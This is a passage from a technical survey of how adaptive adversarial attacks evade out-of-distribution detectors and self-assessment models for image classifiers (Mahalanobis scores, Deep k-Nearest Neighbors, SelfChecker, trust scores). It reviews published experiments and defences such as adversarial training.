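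That conclusion is too strong, because a detector can outperform others and still be vulnerable to the attack. The attack also minimised the distance for the unshifted image, whereas the full detector shifts the pixels before measuring the distance. Lee and colleagues say this shift was very useful for detecting the noise images, which suggests their attack didn't target the full detector.

Later attacks did much more damage. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) includes an attack written for the Mahalanobis score and calls existing detectors "extremely brittle". Its attacks target the detector rather than the classifier, and can make a familiar image look unfamiliar or the reverse.

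*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports a difficult test in which CIFAR-100 images are familiar and CIFAR-10 images are not. Before the attack, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 97.98%. The attack changed each pixel value in the unfamiliar images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a single step in an ordinary image file. The AUC fell to 41.33%, so the score usually rated an attacked unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one.

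The same experiment tested the Relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole. Its AUC fell less, from 97.11% to 71.84%. This is one of the better results for an improved distance, but a detector that loses 25 points to such a small change is still far from secure.

Class averages also matter less to the Mahalanobis score than its formula suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignored the class labels. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected the Carlini–Wagner attack with an AUC of 81.2%, compared with 85.7% for the original, with neither version tuned on that attack. On a simpler iterative attack, the AUCs were 99.2% and 99.5%. The score mostly detects embeddings that are unusual for the network in general, so replacing the class averages with something more elaborate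 is unlikely to fix it.

It is now widely accepted that Mahalanobis detection remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a detector for medical scans, cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't retest it.

### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

The most detailed recent test, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), uses an attack that changes an image so much that people no longer recognise it, while the network still gives it the original label. At each step, the attack adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for that label. If the image is then closer to the original than a chosen distance, the attack pushes it back out to that distance.

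Borji's main tests used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 that classifies 93.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Even when the change was about as large as the image content, the network gave every attacked image its original label with nearly 100% confidence. In a small recognition test, five people identified 85% of the unaltered images but only 9% of those at a distance of 12, for which they usually chose "cannot tell". Another network, a VGG-11, still recognised almost half the images at a distance of 16, so some traces of the original class evidently survived.

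The detectors were set to flag 5% of genuine images. Two detectors based on the network's output, the highest softmax probability and a related measure called the energy score, flagged none of the attacked images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, compared with 70% of unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. However, it also flagged every image at a distance of only 1, where people still recognised 88% of them, so it was rejecting readable images with correct labels.

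Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the quantity that the attack minimises:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, d_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x'),$$

where CE is the classification loss for the original label $y$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the distance penalty. The table gives the results at a distance of about 12, both for ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

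| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | ResNet-18: label kept | ResNet-18: flagged | Transformer: label kept | Transformer: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

On ResNet-18, a weight of 0.001 reduced detection from 100% to zero without lowering the attack's success or the size of the change. Success began to drop sharply at a weight of 0.05, where 77% of images kept their label, and fell to 16% at 0.1. Borji attributes this to the distance penalty overwhelming the rest of the attack. With ten classes, chance would give roughly 11%, so a heavy penalty may simply pull embeddings towards whichever class is nearest.

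A weight of 0.001 is large enough to matter if Borji's penalty uses the squared distance. Averaged over the training images, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class centre equals the number of values in the embedding, which is 512 for ResNet-18. The weighted penalty would then be about 0.5 for a typical image and more for an outlier. An image classified with nearly 100% confidence has a classification loss close to zero, so the attack can lower its total loss mainly by reducing the distance.

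The attack also evaded a Mahalanobis detector fitted to separate data, again reducing its detection rate from 100% to zero. Borji concludes that the attacker needs to know only that such a detector is in use, not its parameters. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because both detectors appear to use embeddings from the same network, and the attacker still needs that network's gradients. Images made on one network often don't work on another. At a distance of 12, VGG-11 gave the original label to only half the images made on ResNet-18, and the transformer gave it to only a quarter.

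The evasion worked equally well on a ResNet-18 hardened by adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. This network still classified 45% of images correctly under a standard small-change attack. With a weight of 0.001, every attacked image kept its label, and detection again fell from 100% to zero for both detectors.

On the transformer, the detector was weak even before the attacker tried to avoid it, flagging 1% of images at a distance of 1 and 50% at a distance of 16. The attack worked over a narrower range of weights, since its success began to fall at a weight of 0.01. Borji trained this small transformer from scratch, and it classified only 83.2% of ordinary images correctly, so the result may not apply to large pretrained transformers.

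Borji also tried other detectors on ResNet-18, including one with a separate covariance matrix for each class and one that used an earlier layer. Attacking the original detector reduced the per-class detector's detection rate from 95% to zero, but the earlier-layer detector still flagged 22% of images. When the attack penalised distance at both layers, none of these detectors flagged any images, and every image kept its label.

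The per-class version at first seemed to resist the attack because it flagged 100% of adapted images. But Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit it, and it also flagged 77% of new genuine images. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since a covariance matrix for 512 numbers has 131,328 separate entries and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

The k-NN detector had the better average on ordinary unfamiliar images, but it flagged none of the attacked images, even when the attack had no distance penalty to help it evade detection. Borji explains that the attacked images' embeddings still pointed in nearly the same direction as training embeddings. An attack that keeps lowering the loss may make an embedding longer without turning it much, and the detector removes that difference when it scales embeddings to length 1.

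These experiments come from a single-author preprint. They show that a detector can accept nonsense, but not that it will accept a wrong label, because the network's label never changes. The attack could also change the image beyond recognition, whereas LOTS had to keep its changes hard to see. An attacker who wanted a wrong label could add that label to the loss and keep the same distance penalty, but Borji didn't test this. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density did produce wrong labels, though, and that score stores no class averages. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that OpenMax's use of a single average made the attack convenient but was not the underlying cause of the vulnerability.

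### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Feature-distance detectors can also fail without an attacker. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while users want to know whether the input comes from a different source. The two can differ because a classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs need not learn what makes an airplane different from both.

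Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the embeddings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. The unaltered dog images were already in a trusted region, where an attacker would deliberately move an image's embedding.

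Li and colleagues also tried to find the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. They trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have, using four networks trained on ImageNet. On difficult sets of unfamiliar images, even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. The test only rules out clean separation with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better, but the result is strong evidence that the networks had discarded useful information.

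Distance-based detectors also make errors because the distance includes features that don't help to identify unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding improved the Mahalanobis AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a defender can't choose them without knowing which images to expect.

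Distance methods still often work in practice. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues' detector caught 90.9% of images from an unfamiliar scene dataset, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes get reasonable results on standard tests, but object that these results depend on the unfamiliar images happening to have unusual features.

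Sun and colleagues also tried to improve the embeddings themselves with contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. This reduced the share of unfamiliar images that k-NN wrongly accepted from 29.15% to 11.07%, probably because tighter classes leave more empty space between them. But the training still relies on the known labels, so it does little to make the network learn differences that don't separate the known classes.

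Combining several layers is a more direct answer, since earlier layers may keep details that the last one discards. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the final one. Li and colleagues don't dispute that scores can improve, but argue that no adjustment based only on familiar data can reveal which features will matter. They make this point specifically about Relative Mahalanobis, the score that held up better under attack.

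Sun and colleagues also show theoretically that k-NN can match the decisions of an ideal statistical detector. But their theory models distances between embeddings, so if the network has removed a difference between two images, the theory can't recover it. The guarantee for OpenMax has the same limit.

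## Why self-assessment models share the weakness

Classifiers make mistakes on familiar inputs too, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors. A **self-assessment model** estimates whether a classifier's prediction on a given input is likely to be correct. Many of these models base their estimate on the classifier's embeddings, so an attacker who can move an embedding may be able to get a high reliability score for a wrong answer.

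### Judging the answer instead of the input

An OOD detector estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, while a self-assessment model estimates whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which can happen on ordinary inputs. If a digit classifier reads a smudged 7 as a 1, a good OOD detector should accept the image, but a good self-assessment model should flag the prediction. A classifier can also be right about an unusual input, as when one trained on photographs correctly labels a pencil drawing of a cat. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) treats the two methods as complementary, since a system could check the input first and then the prediction.

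Self-assessment also differs from calibration, which is about whether stated probabilities are right on average. A classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 images right and states 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 100 errors. Jiang and colleagues point out that calibration methods typically don't change how predictions are ranked by confidence, so adjusting the probabilities usually doesn't help separate the errors from the correct predictions.

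The softmax probability is a crude form of self-assessment, and it is often high even when the prediction is wrong. When Xiao and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, 75% of its incorrect predictions had a softmax probability above 70%.

### The trust score: a ratio of two distances

The trust score compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Jiang and colleagues first discard a chosen fraction of each class's training examples, those in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. The score is then

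$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, \text{nearest other class})}{d(x, \text{predicted class})},$$

where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest remaining example. If the closest example of the predicted class is 2 away and the closest example of any other class is 6 away, the score is 3. If the distances are the other way round, the score is one third, a warning that the classifier may have chosen the wrong class.

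The score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence only on low-dimensional data. On image networks, it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. The score's advantage also shrank as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, under certain assumptions, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the data. One assumption is that an input much closer to one class than to another is more likely to belong to the closer class. This is reasonable for natural inputs, but a feature-matching attack produces inputs for which it is false, at least when distances are measured between the network's own features.

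### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors: support at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel designed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to check whether the training data support a prediction at every layer of the network. It needs the training images and a separate calibration set, which is a group of labelled images that nobody used for training. For a new input, it works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record its embedding at each layer.
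2. At each layer, find the $k$ training images whose embeddings point in the most similar directions, and note their labels. The experiments used $k = 75$.
3. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity, $\alpha(x, j)$.
4. Find the share of calibration images whose nonconformity for their own correct label is at least as large:

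$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{a \in A : a \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|},$$

where $A$ is the list of nonconformities from the calibration set.

5. Answer with the label that has the largest $p_j$. That value is the answer's **credibility**.

The method also gives a "confidence", one minus the second-largest $p_j$, which measures how well the method can rule out other labels. Credibility measures how well the training data support the chosen label. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high for most inputs, so they focused on credibility.

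With 75 neighbours at each of a network's four layers, there are 300 to count. Suppose 290 of the neighbours of a handwritten 6 are labelled 6 and ten disagree. If 500 of 750 calibration images have ten or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 67%. Now suppose an attacker changes the image so that the network classifies it as a 5. All 75 neighbours at the first layer and 25 at the second are still labelled 6, but the other 200 are labelled 5. The method answers "5" with 100 disagreeing neighbours. If only 15 calibration images have 100 or more, the credibility is 2%, which exposes the attack even though the answer is wrong.

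Natural outliers also had low credibility. When Papernot and McDaniel gave photographs from CIFAR-10 to a network trained on house numbers, the average softmax probability was 52% and the average credibility was 15%. They also tried three attacks aimed at the classifier, and most of the method's wrong answers on the attacked images had low credibility.

### SelfChecker: layers that disagree with the output

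Xiao and colleagues' SelfChecker is based on the observation that a network's inner layers sometimes indicate the right class when its output is wrong. Like Feinman and colleagues' detector, it uses kernel density estimation, but it fits a separate density for every class at every layer. For a new input, each layer's prediction is the class with the highest density at that layer.

Only some layers are useful for checking a prediction, so SelfChecker chooses which ones to count. For each class the network might predict, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on a set of validation images and keeps the one that best separates correct from incorrect predictions. A network with 16 layers has 65,535 combinations. In use, SelfChecker raises an alarm if most of the chosen layers indicate a different class from the one the network predicted.

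In one example from the paper, a three-layer network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1. The classes inferred from the three layers are 1, 6 and 6, so SelfChecker raises an alarm if it uses all of them. SelfChecker can also suggest an alternative label, called advice, which it uses as a second check. It cancels an alarm if the advice matches the network's prediction and raises one if the advice contradicts a prediction that had passed.

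On average across ten combinations of image dataset and network, SelfChecker caught 60.56% of wrong predictions and raised false alarms on 2.04% of correct ones. Its advice was less useful, raising accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on datasets with ten classes and lowering it by about 0.65 points on the one with 100. Xiao and colleagues focused on non-adversarial inputs and left deliberate attacks to later work.

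### The argument in three premises

These designs differ a good deal, but the same argument applies to all of them:

1. The self-assessment model receives the input only as features that the classifier computes.
2. It gives a high score when these features resemble those of correctly classified training examples of the predicted class.
3. By changing an input slightly, an attacker can make the classifier mislabel it and give it such features.

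If all three premises are true, the self-assessment model will give some wrong answers a high score. A better density estimate or more training data won't prevent this by itself, because the score depends only on the features and the predicted label. Two inputs with the same features and predicted label must get the same score, even if one shows a panda and the other a school bus.

The words "correctly classified" describe OpenMax better than the newer designs. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and SelfChecker group training images by their true labels, including images the network misclassified. This makes little difference in practice because, as Xiao and colleagues note, a trained network makes few errors on its training data.

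### Checks that don't use the classifier's features

A self-assessment model can avoid the first premise by using information from outside the classifier. The trust score, for example, can be computed from any representation, including raw pixels or an embedding learned without labels. An attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the score computed from the other representation.

Some evidence suggests that raw pixels are harder to attack than deep features. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked both Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that compares the pixels of handwritten digits. When no pixel could change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the plain classifier read 85.1% of digits correctly, while the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors fell to 17.4%. Without a fixed limit, the attack reduced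 the plain classifier's accuracy to 9.9%, but with an average change of 6.57 in Euclidean distance. An average change of 2.16 was enough to reduce the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to zero.

But pixel distance is a reasonable guide only for simple images such as handwritten digits, which are centred and all the same size. Xiao and colleagues doubt that distance between raw inputs can capture similarity properly, so they use the network's features.

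They also tested SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars that learns to reconstruct normal images and raises an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. It doesn't rely on the classifier's features. On the ordinary image classifiers, it caught only 10.65% of errors on average, far fewer than SelfChecker. The comparison is a little unfair, because SelfOracle was built for video. On two driving networks it caught 77% and 81% of errors, though SelfChecker caught 99% and 93%. So a check that doesn't use the classifier's features can be much worse at finding natural mistakes, which are what most users want it to find.

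An embedding from a separate network is a compromise between pixels and the classifier's own features. The attacker then has a second distance to reduce, but that distance also has a gradient, so an attacker who has both networks can add the two distances and follow the gradient of the sum. The change to the image would probably have to be larger, by an amount that depends on how different the networks are.

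### Agreement across several layers

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and SelfChecker both narrow the second premise, because a high score requires more than an embedding that looks right at one layer. This should help, since Sabour and colleagues' attack was much weaker at early layers.

Early layers are hard for an attack to match because they keep much of the original picture. An image whose first-layer embedding resembles that of a 5 will usually contain strokes where a 5 has them. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses the same number of neighbours from every layer, so in the example with four layers, an attack that doesn't change the first-layer embedding leaves at least 75 neighbours whose labels differ from the predicted class.

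SelfChecker is less strict. It needs only about half of the chosen layers to support the prediction, and an attacker who has the system can look up which layers those are. The layers are chosen to catch natural errors, not to resist attacks. On a set of clothing images, using all 16 layers of a VGG-16 caught 209 of 625 errors, while the chosen layers caught 317. Xiao and colleagues rightly conclude that more layers don't make a better checker for natural errors. However, leaving layers out also means that an attack has fewer layers to match.

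SelfChecker also simplifies the features before it compares them. At convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, it averages each filter's output over all positions. It also drops feature values that hardly vary across the training images. These steps make the densities easier to estimate, but an attacker can disturb the discarded details without affecting the votes.

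### The first attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Experiments can test the third premise more directly than the others. Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own method with Sabour and colleagues' feature matching. Each image's guide was the training image from another class with the nearest first-layer embedding. They expected the later layers to match once the first one did.

The attack changed the method's answer for 19.6% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and for 70.0% of house numbers when the limit was 0.1. These limits are large, equal to about 76 and 25 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, compared with 10 in most of Sabour and colleagues' experiments.

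Papernot and McDaniel say that the successful images they show were all either ambiguous to people or so altered that they showed the wrong digit. If so, these images don't satisfy the third premise, since a picture that looks like a 5 is not a misclassified 6. This fits the explanation that matching the first layer means redrawing part of the picture. However, Papernot and McDaniel judged the images by eye and did not test how a group of people would read them.

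Their attack was also weaker than it had to be, because it aimed at a single guide image. The method only counts the labels of the nearest training images, so an attacker just needs most of those images to have the wrong label.

### Making the neighbour count smooth

Counting neighbours directly gives an attacker no useful gradient. A training image either is or isn't among the 75 nearest, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the count exactly the same. Sitawarin and Wagner solved this by replacing the cut-off with a smooth curve, the sigmoid $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha u})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. (Here $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the curve and has nothing to do with nonconformity.) Their attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

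$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\,\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(z+\delta)\| - \eta_\lambda\big),$$

where $z$ is the original image, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are selected training images and $f_\lambda$ is the embedding at layer $\lambda$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for images of the wanted wrong class and −1 for images of the original class. The threshold $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance from a training image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.

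If a training image of the wrong class is much further away than $\eta_\lambda$, its term is close to 1. The term falls towards 0 as the attacked image moves within that distance, and moving even closer barely lowers it further. The attack therefore concentrates on training images near the cut-off, where a small change can add another neighbour, whereas LOTS reduces the distance to one fixed target. In the experiments, the attack used 75 training images, all from the wrong class it was meant to produce.

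The table compares this smooth attack with the earlier guide-image attack on handwritten digits. The credibility column gives the average for unattacked images in the first row and for successful attacks in the other rows.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Average change (Euclidean) | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | – | 66.4% |
| Guide image | 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 2.66 | 8.1% |
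| Smooth count | 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 3.48 | 10.4% |
| Guide image | About 3.48 in total | 50.0% | 3.44 | 13.9% |
| Smooth count | About 3.48 in total | 0.6% | 3.38 | 37.6% |
| Smooth count | None, but small changes preferred | 0.0% | 2.16 | 4.8% |

At a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the smooth attack also reduced accuracy to zero. It succeeded far more often than the guide-image attack at the same limits, so the earlier test greatly understated how easily an attacker could change the method's answer.

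### Wrong answers with low credibility

Papernot and Frosst reply in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, on their research blog, that this is not enough to defeat the method. An effective attack would have to produce high credibility in the wrong class, so that no threshold could separate attacked images from genuine ones. Most of the attacked images had low credibility, so they think the test is not enough to judge the method's robustness. They also object that the attack targeted the nearest class, which makes the task easier and yields ambiguous images, such as a 3 whose loops are closed to form an 8.

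The objection is right that a self-assessment model works if it gives a wrong answer a low score. The same standard applies to the first test, whose success rates of 19.6% and 70.0% also counted changed answers regardless of their credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested a threshold that rejected every answer with a credibility below 10%. It still let through 28% of attacked images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2, and 43% when the limit was 0.3. The threshold also lowered accuracy on genuine digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, because it rejected many correct answers.

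Rejecting some genuine images is built into the method. Credibility comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits how often a correct label can get a low score. If the calibration images and the new images come from the same source, the correct label's $p_j$ falls below 10% for at most about one genuine image in ten, so a 10% threshold can reject up to roughly that share of genuine images, and a 38% threshold up to roughly 38%. The guarantee doesn't limit how many attacked images pass, because the attacker chooses them and they no longer come from the same source.

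The most worrying result for the method is that attacks with a total change of about 3.4 had an average credibility of 37.6%, more than half the average for genuine digits. The reply doesn't discuss this result. The attack wasn't designed to maximise credibility, and Sitawarin and Wagner expect that using more training images, running more steps or lowering $\eta$ might raise it further.

It is less clear whether such images still look like the original digit. A change of 3.4 is just below the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people might begin to notice their attack on kernel density. Sitawarin and Wagner write that attacks that limited the total change often altered the digit meaningfully, for example by fading the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. Attacks that limited the change to each pixel spread it over the whole image and usually left the digit's meaning intact, but the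 resulting images had lower credibility.

In the example that Sitawarin and Wagner show, most neighbours of the attacked images had the wrong label at every layer except the first, where they generally still had the right one. An attacker can reliably change the answer of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and can sometimes also obtain moderate credibility, but none of these attacks regularly produced wrong answers with both high credibility and an unambiguous image. The attacks also required access to the network, the training images and the calibration set, and the stronger attack was tested only on handwritten digits.

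### Direct tests and inferences

There is less evidence that the other self-assessment designs share this weakness. For the trust score, the threat is inferred from the formula. If an attacker moves an input's embedding very close to one training example of the wrong class, the denominator approaches zero and the score becomes extremely large, almost regardless of the other classes. Jiang and colleagues don't test an attack in their main experiments.

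SelfChecker probably shares this weakness too, because an attacker could extend Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density to each layer that SelfChecker counts. We don't know how visible the change to the input would have to be. On images of digits, evading a single layer nearly doubled the average change, and evading several might require more.

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) describes SelfChecker++, which extends SelfChecker to deliberate attacks and detected 70.09% of adversarial examples on average. When it raises an alarm, it uses a generative network to create a similar image that fits the training data better, and classifies that image instead. In the paper's threat model, the attacker tries to make the classifier give a wrong answer, and avoiding the alarm isn't a stated goal, so the 70%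 is best read as a result for attacks on the classifier. The replacement step also depends on the alarm, so an attacked image that doesn't trigger it goes through unchanged.

The same inference applies to NeighborAgg, a later design that combines the classifier's output with information about neighbouring training examples. According to *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), NeighborAgg can raise the classifier's confidence score where an input's neighbours from the same class are close together. An attacker would try to move an input into such a region.

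| Design | What it compares | Evidence that an attacker can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Class scores with class averages | Direct, but without its rejection threshold |
| Kernel density | One layer with all training images of the class | Direct, with larger changes needed on digits |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Neighbours' labels at every layer | Direct for wrong answers, partial for high credibility |
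| SelfChecker | Densities at chosen layers | Inferred from the attacks on kernel density |
| Trust score on network features | Distances to two classes | Inferred from the formula |
| NeighborAgg | Neighbours and the classifier's output | Inferred from the design |

The Mahalanobis score also belongs with the directly tested methods, although its designers built it to detect unusual inputs rather than wrong answers.

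### Why average accuracy hides the failure

A self-assessment model can fail completely against an attacker and still look good on average. Suppose it rates 9,000 natural inputs as reliable, and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly. An attacker then submits 98 altered inputs. The classifier mislabels all of them, and the self-assessment model rates every one as reliable.

| Inputs rated reliable | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
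|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98.0% |
| Attacked | 98 | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 9,098 | 8,820 | 96.9% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, which an operator might attribute to a slightly harder batch of images. Yet the rating was wrong for every attacked input, and the attack caused more than a third of the 278 errors. An attacker who needs only one particular error, such as a door opening for the wrong face, would lower accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

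The average is taken over inputs that were not chosen to exploit the self-assessment model. An attacker chooses inputs because the model will rate them highly, so 98% reliability on natural inputs is almost no evidence of reliability on the attacker's inputs. SelfChecker's 60.56% detection rate has the same limitation because it was measured on natural errors.

Reporting attacked inputs separately is better, but the result then depends heavily on the attack. Papernot and McDaniel found that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classified 94.4% of handwritten digits correctly under an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for ordinary classifiers, and 16.8% under a simpler iterative attack that allowed larger changes. Its accuracy was 0.6% under an attack that Sitawarin and Wagner built around the method's neighbour count.

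## Defences and their limits

A defender can make it harder to move an image's embedding into a trusted region, limit how much the confidence score can change, or examine the input in some other way.

### Making features hard to move

**Adversarial training** changes the network itself. For each training image, the algorithm looks for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image:

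$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is an attack of size at most $\epsilon$, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. The attack takes several gradient steps for every image, so training takes several times longer.

Adversarial training rewards correct labels but does not directly constrain embeddings. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested whether it still makes embeddings harder to move. They compared standard ResNet-50 networks with ones trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 3.0, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3.0 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image moves each value by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. They then altered one photograph to bring its last hidden layer close to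 that of another, much as Sabour and colleagues had done.

On the ordinary network, the altered photograph's embedding nearly matched the target's while the photograph still looked like the original. On the adversarially trained network, the attack couldn't get close to the target embedding until the change was much larger than 3.0. When the change to this network's input was practically unlimited, the altered image came to resemble the target, even if the attack started from random noise or the target belonged to a class outside the training data. OpenMax needs features like these, which are hard to match without making the images look alike.

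On ImageNet, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 57.9%. It raised accuracy under attacks of length 3.0 from 0.1% to only 35.2%. On an easier version with nine broad classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.0% to 92.4%, and accuracy under attack rose from 4.7% to 81.9%.

Engstrom and colleagues didn't test OpenMax or any other distance-based score. To pass such a score, an attacker only has to get within its threshold, not match the target closely, so their result suggests that the attack becomes harder but doesn't show how much harder.

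### What a distance check can still detect

Adversarial training may also make the remaining attacks harder to detect. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) sampled feature vectors from 1,000 images at four depths of a ResNet-50 and plotted them in two dimensions. On an ordinary network, attacked and unaltered images already differed after the first block of layers and hardly overlapped after the last. On an adversarially trained network, the two groups matched closely, although some attacks still succeeded. The paper concludes that these successful attacks produce features that resemble normal ones, and that methods for detecting attacks on ordinary networks fail on adversarially trained ones.

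The plots don't fully support that conclusion. Siddiqui and Breuel ran no detector, and such two-dimensional plots distort distances. Many attacks on an adversarially trained network also fail, and a failed attack would leave the features close to normal. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that, after adversarial training, the features of unaltered images still form a more compact pattern than those of attacked images. Adversarial training therefore probably reduces the difference that a distance check relies on, without eliminating it.

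The clear separation of adversarial from natural images on ordinary networks is not very reassuring either, because it comes from attacks that target the label rather than the embedding. Sabour and colleagues' feature-matching images had embeddings that passed for natural ones on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner likewise concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

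Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining only the late layers on attacked images failed to make a network robust, while retraining the early layers produced most of the robustness. On ImageNet, the middle layers also contributed. A defender therefore can't expect to fix an ordinary network by hardening only its final stage, which is the part that OpenMax replaces.

### Weak inner layers in "robust" networks

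A network can give correct labels under ordinary attacks and still have inner features that are easy to disturb. Yu, Gao and Xu (*LAFEAT*, 2021) examined seven networks whose designers had reported high robustness. They trained a small classifier on an inner layer's features, then altered images to raise that classifier's loss. The disturbance spread through the later layers and often made the final label wrong, even though the networks had resisted the usual attack on their output.

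Yu and colleagues suspect that these defences were too specialised against the usual attack. They limit their claim to "certain" robust models, and on TRADES, a well-tested form of adversarial training, their full method only matched the best published attack. But *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already found that inner layers remain highly vulnerable after standard adversarial training, and proposed training those layers against attacks as well.

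These results matter for any score that measures distance at an inner layer, because adversarial training is applied only to the network's final output. They don't show how easily an attacker could reach a particular class average in an adversarially trained network. Borji's attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 is more direct evidence. It evaded a Mahalanobis detector completely, though it allowed large visible changes.

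### Attacks that start outside the training data

Adversarial training uses only images close to the training images, but an attacker can start from any image. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from several kinds of starting image. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, the same limit as in training. An attack succeeded if the network gave the image the attacker's target label.

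| Starting images | Success, random target class | Success, least likely target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |

With random targets, noise succeeded almost four times as often as familiar images, and unfamiliar photographs about twice as often. The advantage of noise nearly disappeared when the target was the class the network ranked least likely. An attacker who will accept any wrong label is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who needs a particular label.

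These attacks didn't have to pass a distance check, which might have rejected some of the images. Sehwag and colleagues did test ODIN, a detector that relies on softmax confidence, on an ordinary network. ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed 81.6% of internet photographs attacked within the same limit of 8/255.

Sehwag and colleagues also tried adding a "background" class as a defence, training it on attacked versions of 5,000 unfamiliar images. With ImageNet images in that class, the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 photographs instead reduced it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to images from a different source. Accuracy on familiar images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one extra dataset and 3.1 points with four. Bendale and Boult's objection to rubbish classes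 still applies, because nobody can collect examples of everything an attacker might start from.

### Bounding how far the score can move

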